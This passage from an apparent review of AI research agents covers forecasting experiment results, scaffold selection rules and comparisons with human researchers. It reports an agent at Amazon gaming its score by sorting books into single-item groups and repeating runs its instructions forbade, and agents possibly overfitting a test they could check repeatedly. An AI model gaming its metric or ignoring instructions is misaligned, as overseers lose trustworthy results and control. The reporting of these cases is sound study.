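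More reasoning improved the stronger models' forecasts. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while the two weakest models' scores barely changed. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favored their own ideas. Which model wrote the code also made little difference. In a separate test, two different models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within 0.25σ of each other.

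### TasteVal's prediction test

The Kaggle forecasters had no record of earlier experiments, but a researcher in the middle of a project usually has one. Sherburn and Jaffe tested forecasting with such a record on 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs. The experiments covered four of the eight tasks, and people had proposed some of them. The model read the task, the description of the next experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run, then predicted the next experiment's validation score.

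Sherburn and Jaffe divided each prediction's error by the average change between earlier consecutive scores. Suppose the scores so far are 3.60, 3.50 and 3.54. The changes are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so a prediction that misses the next score by 0.035 has a scaled error of 0.035/0.07, or 0.5. They capped each scaled error at 2, so that a few very bad predictions could not dominate the result, and averaged within each task and then across tasks.

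Two simple rules serve as baselines for judging forecasts. Always predicting the run's last score has an error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far has an error of 0.561. No forecaster could reach zero error, because scores vary with the seed. To estimate the error this variation causes, Sherburn and Jaffe repeated 24 experiments nine times each. They found that someone who knew every experiment's true average score would still have an error of 0.211.

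Models have closed about half of the gap between an error of 0.608 and the estimated floor of 0.211, which implies an error of roughly 0.41. Measured from the better of the two simple rules, they have closed about 43% of the gap. The real floor is probably higher than 0.211, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description. If so, the models are closer to the floor than these figures suggest.

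The forecasting error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The compute multiplier, however, has doubled every three months since December 2025. If better forecasting were the main reason for that acceleration, the error might have fallen faster over the same period, though the two scales are hard to compare. Sherburn and Jaffe did not report how well human experts predict the same scores, so it is unclear from the test whether models forecast better than people.

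### Knowing how sure to be

In TasteVal's test and Bansal and colleagues' test, each forecast was a single number with no statement of confidence. Zheng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that the more confident forecasts were right more often. This makes it possible to act on the confident forecasts and run experiments to settle the rest.

The reliability of forecasts can change during a project. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied agents that improve machine learning programs by hill-climbing. They built 366 pairs of proposed changes from the agents' logs and asked language models which change in each pair would work better. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and they counted a verdict only if the two answers agreed, using agreement as a simple signal of confidence.

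At the start of a project, the models gave a verdict on 76% of pairs, and 82.8% of those verdicts were right. Once the agent had accumulated at least three successful changes, they gave a verdict on 85% of pairs, but only 56.9% were right. That is about 13 wrong verdicts per 100 pairs early on and 37 later. The fact that successful changes become rarer as a project goes on cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because exactly one of the two changes had worked in 296 of the 366 pairs.

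Ji and Ding recovered all of the lost accuracy by showing the models a short list of similar changes from the same project and whether each had worked. Late in a project, this raised accuracy to 83.5% but lowered the share of pairs with a verdict to 77%. Showing the full history helped less, raising accuracy to only 70.8%. An agent that uses its forecasts to decide which runs to skip therefore needs to check those forecasts against recent results, especially after a series of successes.

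### From better forecasts to better choices

Several studies link forecasting to better experiment choice, where "better" means leading to a higher score. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They asked Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes to how language models are trained or run, with and without records of past experiments. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

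With the records, the model also chose better candidates. When it picked three out of 16, the gain it lost by missing the best candidate fell by an average of 58%. In a longer test with eight rounds and 24 picks in total, the best gain it found was 15.8% higher with records than without. The model received the same new candidates in each round and could pick the same number with or without records, so the difference came from its choices. The longer test covered only one setting, with five repetitions.

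A forecaster that ranks experiments more accurately overall can still choose worse ones. In a task about making a language model run faster, Opus 5 with records had a rank correlation of 0.88, against 0.62 for a simple method that averages the results of similar past experiments. Yet the simple method's picks lost 1.62 tokens per second, compared with 2.53 for Opus 5's. Rank correlation depends on the order of every candidate, including the poor ones, while a good choice depends only on getting the top few right.

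Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, found a similar benefit in a working agent. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidate programs and a language model chose one to run. Across 20 tasks, choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684, where 1 matches the best published result. Choosing by forecast raised the average to 0.711, and letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best gave 0.748, not counting the extra compute. Forecasts alone therefore achieved about two-fifths of the gain from running every candidate. The researchers asked the model only to compare candidates because predictions of exact scores had been unreliable in early trials.

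TasteVal could offer a broader test, because it measures both forecasting and how efficiently a model does research. Sherburn and Jaffe argue that accurate forecasts should directly raise the compute multiplier, but they do not report whether the better forecasters had higher multipliers. Even a correlation would not show that better forecasting raises the multiplier, since newer models tend to do better on both measures.

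### Forecasts and competing explanations

In all of these studies, the best choice is the candidate with the highest score. None of them tests whether a good forecaster picks the run that would separate two explanations. The difference is clear from another way of writing expected information gain, which gives the same result as the earlier formula:

EIG(run) = H(outcome) − Σ P(cause) × H(outcome | cause)

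The first term is the uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the team knew the true cause, so it doesn't help them find that cause.

Suppose the recipe team is considering two runs. The first is the filter run with the old schedule, in which the extra point has a 50% chance of staying. If the team knew what caused the extra point, it could predict the result with certainty, so the run yields the full 1 bit of information about the cause. The second uses the full new recipe with a learning rate so high that training fails half the time, whatever caused the extra point. When training succeeds, the score is always 61. This result is just as uncertain, but knowing the cause wouldn't help the team predict it, so the run yields no information.

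A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give both runs the same 50%. To tell the runs apart, it would have to forecast each run's score twice, once assuming the filter was responsible and once assuming the schedule was. None of these studies asks models for such forecasts. Wang and colleagues leave open the related question of how a research system should balance an immediate improvement against knowledge that would help with later decisions.

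## How agents pick the next experiment

In most research agents, the language model and its scaffold together determine the next experiment. A selection rule in the scaffold picks an earlier attempt to build on, and the model proposes a change to it. The rule can therefore prevent an informative experiment even if the model forecasts well, and a good rule helps little if the model proposes poor changes.

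### Keeping a change if the score improves

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), the hill-climbing system mentioned earlier, follows the simplest rule, which is to keep a change if the score improves and otherwise discard it. The agent edits a single file containing a small language model and its training program, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks how well it predicts held-out text. It can do about 100 runs in a night.

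Kahn reports in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, the 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster.

The rule uses only the new score and the best score so far. The model can propose an ablation, but the rule gives it little reason to. If removing a component lowers the score, the result shows that the component matters, but the loop treats it like any other failed attempt.

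The agent's instructions can lessen this. A modified copy of *autoresearch* includes a "simplicity criterion", an instruction to keep any change that deletes code without worsening the score, which encourages the agent to try removing things. Suppose the agent removes the longer schedule from the earlier recipe but keeps the filtered data. If the score stays at 61, the agent keeps the simpler recipe. If it falls to 60, the agent restores the schedule and moves on without finding out whether the extra point came from the schedule or a lucky seed.

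The rule also blocks improvements that take two steps. If the filter and the longer schedule help only when combined, each alone leaves the score at 60, so the loop discards both. It reaches 61 only if the model proposes them together. The modified copy advises an agent that has run out of ideas to combine earlier near-misses, but the agent would have to recognize these two flat results as near-misses.

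### Rules that keep more than one attempt

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of six research agents, including autoresearch. AIDE, an agent for machine learning engineering, keeps all its attempts in a tree, with each program branching from the one it modifies. It starts with several independent drafts. After that, it usually improves the best-scoring program in the tree, but sometimes tries to repair a randomly chosen broken one. It never builds on a working program that scores second best.

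AIRA can return to weaker programs because it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to branches that it has rarely tried. The standard formula, known as UCT, is:

value(branch) = average score + c √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the parent program, n is the number of visits to this branch, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a search has made 20 visits, 15 to branch A with an average score of 0.9 and 5 to branch B with an average of 0.7. If c is 0.5, the values are 1.12 for A and 1.09 for B, so the search continues with A. If c is 1, the values are 1.35 for A and 1.47 for B, so the search switches to B.

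The bonus resembles a value for information, since the search has few results from a branch it has rarely tried. But that information is only about how well the branch scores. The bonus is no larger for a run that would distinguish between two explanations of an earlier result.

The AI Scientist v2, which automates research projects from idea to paper, picks the best-scoring program within each of four stages. In Zou and colleagues' setup, the first 10% of steps go to a basic implementation, the next 20% to tuning, 50% to new ideas and the last 20% to ablations. A model also keeps a journal of successes and failures, which is used to decide the next change but not which program to modify. The system runs ablations because its designers set steps aside for them, but they come too late to guide the search for new ideas. With 100 steps, an agent that gets a puzzling result at step 40 doesn't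 reach the ablation stage until step 81.

The AI Scientist v1 writes all its ideas in advance and tests each one separately, so it can't use the results from one idea to choose an experiment for another.

OpenEvolve uses evolutionary search over several populations of programs. It sorts each population into a grid by code length and by how different the programs are, and keeps the best program in each cell. It takes 70% of its starting points from the best programs overall, 20% at random from a population, and the remaining 10% with a preference for higher scores. An ablated program could survive despite a lower score, because it is shorter and might occupy its own cell. But the search would use it only as a starting point for other programs, not as evidence about the component it lacks.

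Other scaffolds have no such rule and let the model decide from its own notes. The Researcher in TasteVal works this way, as do the agents that Wen, Qiu and colleagues built in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents propose ideas, run experiments and iterate, and they outperformed human researchers. An agent with this freedom can run an ablation, abandon its best program or try a new seed at any time, although Fable 5.1 rarely tried new seeds in TasteVal.

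### Comparing the rules on the same tasks

To compare the rules fairly, Zou and colleagues gave all six agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools for editing code and running experiments. In each of 18 tasks, the agent had to improve an established method, such as one for classifying images with few labels or one for making a model leak less about its training data. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with 100 steps per attempt. For most tasks, the score is the improvement on hidden test data divided by the gap between the worst and best possible results, so raising accuracy from 49% to 60% scores 0.11.

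The table includes a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues built after seeing the first results.

| Agent | Selection rule | Mean improvement | Wins against other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Keep if better, then several branches once progress stops | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best program within each of four stages | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| autoresearch | Keep if better | 0.192 | 56.2% |
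| AIDE | Improve the best program or repair a broken one | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, tested one by one | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 28.4% |

Among the original six rules, the simplest and the most elaborate nearly tied for first place. Zou and colleagues suggest that the best rule depends on how often small changes help. Autoresearch came first on the nine tasks where improvements were common, but sixth of seven on the nine where they were rare.

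The evidence for this explanation is weak. On the tasks with rare improvements, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.067 and autoresearch 0.035, but two of the nine tasks account for nearly all of the difference. Zou and colleagues also grouped the tasks after the runs, based on the agents' own results. AdaptiveSearch is a better test because it follows autoresearch's rule until progress stops, then explores several branches from its best candidates. It came first, but only by 0.015, and on the same 18 tasks that the idea came from.

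FML-bench doesn't score agents on learning why a change worked. The AI Scientist v2 set aside a fifth of its steps for ablations and still matched autoresearch, but the results don't show whether the ablations helped or whether using those steps for new ideas would have worked better. Zou and colleagues also removed some of the agents' features, including literature search and averaging over several seeds, so the complete systems might rank differently.

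Zou and colleagues' conclusion about breadth has changed since the benchmark's first version in October 2025. With eight tasks, they reported that agents that explored more broadly did better. They measured breadth by turning each version of an agent's code into a list of numbers and calculating how far the versions lay from their average. In the May 2026 version of the benchmark, the same measure correlated only weakly with the final score (0.09, p = 0.09). Runs did slightly better if they moved far from the baseline (a correlation of 0.12) and slightly worse if they spread out in many directions (−0.14). Even these two results are uncertain, because at least one of twelve measures could easily look significant by chance.

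A change in scoring may explain part of the reversal. The earlier version counted an agent's best test result across all its steps. This favors agents that try many different things, because each attempt is another chance at a high score. The newer version selects one program by its validation score and tests only that one.

### The kinds of change a model can propose

A selection rule can only choose among the changes the model proposes, and the scaffold influences those too. Its prompts define a set of operators, which are kinds of change such as writing a new draft, improving a program or fixing a bug. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) combined different sets of operators with greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary rules. They tested the combinations on a smaller version of MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. The best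 combination earned a medal in 47.7% of attempts, up from the previous best of 39.6%.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), which summarizes this work, reports that more advanced search rules brought little benefit with AIDE's operators and that the operators were a key bottleneck. If every operator is designed to raise the score, a better rule for choosing between programs will not produce many ablations.

*ScienceFlow* also describes MLE-STAR, an agent that uses ablations to help choose which code to refine. An ablation can be useful even when it lowers the score, because a large drop shows that the ablated part of the program matters. A hill-climbing agent can therefore have a good reason to run ablations if its scaffold uses the results.

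The variety of the proposals also matters. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025) analyzed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench and measured the variety of model types that agents proposed at the start. Changing the prompt to reduce this variety made the agents perform worse, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. This may still be consistent with the FML-bench result, because an agent in FML-bench starts with a working method. An agent in MLE-bench has to choose a type of model from scratch, so considering several protects it against picking one that it can't get to work.

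### A record of one researcher's taste

Another way to influence the choice is to give the agent a record of what a particular researcher finds worth knowing. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, with agents that develop navigation software for a simulated four-legged robot. Their previous system, modeled on autoresearch, had drifted toward making small refinements to its best configuration.

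Before training starts, agents in the new system must record on a card why they are running the experiment, what they expect, and what result would prove them wrong. They cannot edit these entries later. A component called kkanbu stores one researcher's values and patterns of reasoning as a network of linked statements. In one version of the system, agents consulted kkanbu about what to read, what to run, what to examine in the results, and what to do next, while in the other they made these decisions using only the shared instructions.

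The best policy trained without kkanbu scored 90.96 out of 100 on a weighted success rate, compared with 88.48 for the best one trained with it. Both versions disproved about three quarters of their own hypotheses. The version without kkanbu recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failed prediction because the card had required at least 3, whereas Autoresearch would have kept the change.

Agents with kkanbu tried to adapt the robot's behavior after training in five of their 45 experiments, while agents without it did so in none of their 34. One of the five experiments added a filter that intervenes when the robot is about to hit something, which raised a trained policy's score from 87.54 to 92.43. The 92.43 is probably slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the filter's setting from five options under the same conditions they used for the final score.

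Without kkanbu, separate lines of research also repeated one another's work. The robot was learning from demonstrations that never included a sideways step. About seven lines of research discovered this independently before one created new demonstrations and used them to train the policy that scored 90.96.

A different researcher ran each version, so some of these differences may come from the researchers. Both versions' instructions also contained much of the same taste, which makes kkanbu's effect harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system's structure, including the cards, is enough to prevent drift. But both versions had that structure, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from a comparison with their previous system, which was not part of the controlled experiment.

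### Twelve weeks at Amazon

A poorly chosen experiment wastes little time when each run takes five minutes. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the autoresearch method for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system, with more than 220 experiments in total. A run took 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU for one part and 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs for the other, where it cost about 760 times as much.

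Chandran and colleagues found that the agents chose experiments without weighing expected information gain against compute, and gave a 15-hour run no more thought than a 30-minute ablation. In the cheaper system, the agent spent ten runs in a row on one extra training objective with almost no benefit. It also tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions said this had failed and not to try it again.

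Chandran and colleagues added a second model, the Criticizer, to get the expensive system out of dead ends. It intervened only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five runs, and it suggested a new direction without specifying the code. After the system had spent five runs combining compressed features, the Criticizer identified the input data, not the model, as the problem and suggested a fuller representation of which books customers buy together. Over the next three runs, the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase was among six recommended books rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

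The system engineers had tuned by hand scored 3.79% on the same measure. An agent that could change only settings and architecture reached 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the code reached 4.17%. With another model to fix bugs before each run, the score rose to 5.48%. With the Criticizer added, it reached 6.90% on the best of 11 evaluation dates and averaged 6.18%. Chandran and colleagues added the models one after another, so the later versions also had more time and could build on earlier discoveries. The bug fixer did not choose experiments, which suggests that a good part of the improvement came from better execution.

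While working on an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed that only about 17% of the books had the purchase data that the system needed. It added a way to represent the rest from their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. This was one of its most useful ideas, though it was unrelated to raising the score. The statistics that revealed the gap were in the agent's instructions, and without them the agent would probably have missed the gap.

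The agent in the cheaper system never checked its metric in this way. It raised its main score by sorting books into more and more groups, until many groups contained only one book. Chandran and colleagues had to add a limit and further measures to stop this.

### Whether the rule or the model limits the choice

FML-bench compares different rules for picking the next experiment while keeping the model the same, and the mean scores of the original six agents range from 0.132 to 0.193. TasteVal lets every model choose freely, and Opus 5.5's final score was about five times GPT-4's. The two scales are not directly comparable, and TasteVal's models span three years of progress, but the results suggest that better models have raised scores more than more elaborate rules have. A direct test would run several models with several rules on the same tasks.

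The Amazon results don't show whether the improvement after the Criticizer's advice came from the rule about when to change direction or from a stronger model's judgment. The Criticizer ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the agent proposing the experiments ran on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The choice of the next experiment also depends on how well a model uses the record of earlier runs. Kahn reports that some critics saw autoresearch as a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automating the search for good models and settings. Karpathy replied that a language model that can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments is far more powerful than older methods such as neural architecture search.

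*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested nine search methods on the autoresearch task. Within the same fixed range of settings, classical algorithms beat the language models. An agent that could edit the code was competitive, but the classical algorithms found a similarly good configuration about four times as fast. Although the language models had access to every earlier result, their experiments ran out of GPU memory about as often as random search's did. The models had only 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters, so a frontier model might make better use of earlier results.

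The best method in that study gave a language model access to the internal state of CMA-ES, a classical algorithm that keeps a running statistical summary of which settings work. With this access, even the 0.8-billion-parameter model outperformed every purely classical and purely language-model method. A scaffold can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness by keeping better records for it.

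The scaffold may matter more for ablations than for raising a score. Under most of these rules, a result that explains an improvement but doesn't add to it has no effect on which program the agent modifies next. The AI Scientist v2 and MLE-STAR are exceptions by design, since the first reserves steps for ablations and the second uses their results. A strong model free to choose its experiments might run ablations without being told to, but it would get no credit for them on FML-bench or TasteVal.

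## Comparing agents' choices with researchers' choices

In TasteVal, Sherburn and Jaffe compared models' choices of experiments with researchers' choices by the scores they led to, on problems with a known metric. Other studies have made the comparison in the middle of real investigations, on open problems in AI safety, and on proposals that nobody has carried out yet. Depending on the study, a choice counts as better if a judge prefers it, if it leads to a higher score, or if other researchers would also have made it.

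### The next step in a real investigation

The most direct comparison is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how the company uses its own models in research. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. For each moment, it showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

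The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

This does not show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when it already knew the researcher had chosen badly. Suppose a model and a researcher each independently pick a good next step 70% of the time, and the judge picks a winner at random when both steps are good or both are bad. When the researcher chose badly, the model wins the 70% of cases where its step is good and half of the remaining 30%, for a total of 85%. When the researcher chose well, the model ties in 70% of cases and loses the rest, so it wins 35%. Over all moments, it wins 50%. A model could therefore win 64% of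 detours and still be worse than the researcher.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 30% of moments were detours and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on the rest would beat the researcher 33% of the time overall. It would break even only if detours made up about 68% of moments.

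The second test also shows that the judge does not simply prefer text written by Claude. However, the judge has the outcome of the researcher's step, while nobody carried out the model's suggestion. At a detour, a plausible suggestion can win even if it would also have led to a dead end. A suggestion as good as the researcher's step can lose at a strong moment because only the researcher's step is known to have succeeded.

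These problems matter less for comparing models with one another, because every model faces the same 129 moments. This comparison is Anthropic's main use of the moments, and the rise from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence that models have improved at choosing the next step in a difficult investigation.

### Nine agents against two researchers

Requiring agents to run their experiments tests whether their suggestions work, not just whether they sound good. In the weak-to-strong study mentioned earlier, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, an open problem in AI safety. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong, so that the strong model outperforms the weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

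The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. The two groups had different tasks, since the agents could try anything rather than only tune published methods. The agents probably also had more working time, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in only 112 hours.

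The agents could check their test score as often as they liked, so some of their lead might have come from fitting that test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how their two best methods did on new kinds of data. The best scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which is still double the human baseline. The second best scored 0.75 on math but made the model worse at coding.

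People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents chose the hypotheses, the experiments and what to do after each result.

Without the starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made much less progress, though their score was still almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

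More detailed guidance made agents perform worse. In smaller trials during development, they did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. Without a fixed workflow, they first ran a small test of the assumption behind an idea and committed to full training only if the assumption held. A researcher who ranked experiments by information gained per unit of resources would do the same. Agents also did worse when they had to work from a long list of specific ideas written in advance, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and the agents would otherwise have dropped them after the first bad results.

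Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method uses the strong model's preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, and they tried only this one method. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular models and data they were developed on. An early run on a second dataset could have revealed this, but the agents had little reason to do one because it would not have raised their score.

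### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents with a larger group of people. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). In each round, an agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

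For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety wrote 30 proposals, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals and scored them the same way.

| Choice | Weak-to-strong study | Alignment failures study |
|---|---|---|
| Problem, models and score | People | People |
| Starting direction | People, in the most successful runs | Agents, except in runs that tested human proposals |
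| Training data | People, though agents could filter and reweight it | Agents, within rules that people set |
| Training method | Agents | Agents |
| Next experiment | Agents | Agents |

The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. However, an agent could try a method, see which benchmark it failed on and revise it, while a researcher had to write the whole plan without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than the method's true performance. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

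The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average researcher or the best one. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both had the same core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. So the agents' advantage over the best researcher on deception probably came more from refining the idea than from choosing it.

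In a cleaner test of the choice of idea, Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a researcher's proposal and let the agents in another 30 runs choose their own direction. Both groups could iterate, and they reached similar scores. Starting from a researcher's idea therefore added little, although all the agents had first read a survey of published methods and so could draw on many other human ideas.

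Giving the five agents in a team five different human proposals did not help either. In seven runs on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), these teams began with more varied methods than teams that shared one proposal, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 methods. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where different starting points helped a lot. The weak-to-strong result is less certain because it came from one team of nine agents in each condition, and the two studies also used different problems and setups.

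For a given failure, the agents often stuck to one familiar approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. When Chen and colleagues limited agents to methods that another model rated as surprising, benchmark scores were as good or better for both failures they tried. In simulated conversations, the surprising method was much better for one failure and worse for the other.

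A good first idea matters so little here partly because runs are short. Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, and an agent team that can score 150 methods has many chances to recover from a poor start. It would not have as many chances at Amazon, where a run could take 15 hours.

The choice of benchmarks, which people made, mattered more. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% and made the model worse (−11.9%). When they scored agents on several benchmarks at once, the top methods for all ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on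 models up to 4.7 times larger.

They also tried a production-grade model, where the weak-to-strong method had failed. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. This is better than the result on Sonnet 4, but the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that the agent had been optimizing for.

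### Agreement with other researchers

In both studies, people had already decided what was worth working on. TASTE, the comparison of AI safety proposals described earlier, tests that decision. The meaning of the gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% depends on how Baig and colleagues collected the researchers' preferences.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so TASTE tests how well models judge ideas rather than generate them. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four rating each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their ratings with a partner and revised them. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if a researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had rated them at least two points apart. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences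 with ratings from researchers in a different discussion.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They clearly agreed only after talking, and only on judgments made with strong confidence, where agreement reached 68%. Requiring a two-point difference raised agreement further. One can therefore object that TASTE compares models working alone with people who could confer.

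The objection is partly right. Baig and colleagues compared the preferences of raters who had talked to different partners, so the agreement does not come from one rater persuading another. But the 77% figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, and a researcher working alone might do worse. Strongly confident judgments made before the discussions agreed 59% of the time, about the same as Fable 5's score. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a wider set of pairs, including some with small differences in quality. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

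Part of Fable 5's shortfall comes from pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues note in their summary that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs. On such pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

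Recordings of the discussions show why agreement is hard to use as a measure. About 17% of disagreements happened because one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which an experiment could test. A further 21% came from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, and an experiment could not settle those.

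Published research provides a larger sample of researchers' choices. *IdeaTaste* compares models' proposals with papers from the following year and defines the human level as how closely those papers match one another. The models reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas of the six models, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest, so a match is not a sign of quality.

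The same reviewers scored expected success on a 100-point scale, to test whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that researchers had overlooked. Human papers averaged 71, proposals that matched a paper 54, and unmatched proposals 47, which suggests that most unmatched proposals were weaker. The comparison may favor the human papers, because published papers mostly describe methods that worked and reviewers correctly identified 86% of the models' proposals as AI-generated. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest in TasteVal.

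TastyBench, an earlier benchmark that Baig and colleagues cite, uses how quickly a paper gathers citations as its measure. This rewards choosing work that other researchers quickly build on. An ablation that keeps a laboratory from adopting a useless method could be highly informative and still attract few citations.

### Designs and questions in political science

SnyderBench, a benchmark from political science, evaluates a study's design separately from its choice of question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Language models and PhD candidates then compared the proposals with shortened versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and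 which study would teach more about something important.

On design, graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, but they have preferred the proposals of almost every frontier model released since January 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Older models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which mixes the policy's effect with every other difference between the states. Newer models look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. Finding a natural experiment is much like finding a good control in machine learning.

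The models did much worse on the value of their questions than on design. Only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. The design results may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Snyder had to work with data he could obtain, while the models' proposals only had to sound feasible.

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were more valuable. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful goal in a field like theirs, in which case models could hardly be expected to meet it. But if the grades were only noise, every model would have won about half of its comparisons with Snyder's questions. Most won fewer, so the graders as a whole tended to prefer Snyder's questions, although part of that preference may have come from the graders that were language models.

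## Designing ablations and controls

Political scientists have to look for natural experiments, but machine learning researchers can usually create the comparison they need by changing one part of a method and training again. The hard part is deciding what to change and what to hold constant.

### Drawing up the plan

An ablation plan starts with a list of everything that could explain a method's gain over its baseline, including the new components and any other changes, such as extra parameters, more training data or a better-tuned learning rate.

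The next step is to remove or replace one part of the full method at a time. For example, training without a data filter shows whether filtering helps at all, while replacing the filter with one that discards the same number of documents at random shows whether the choice of documents matters.

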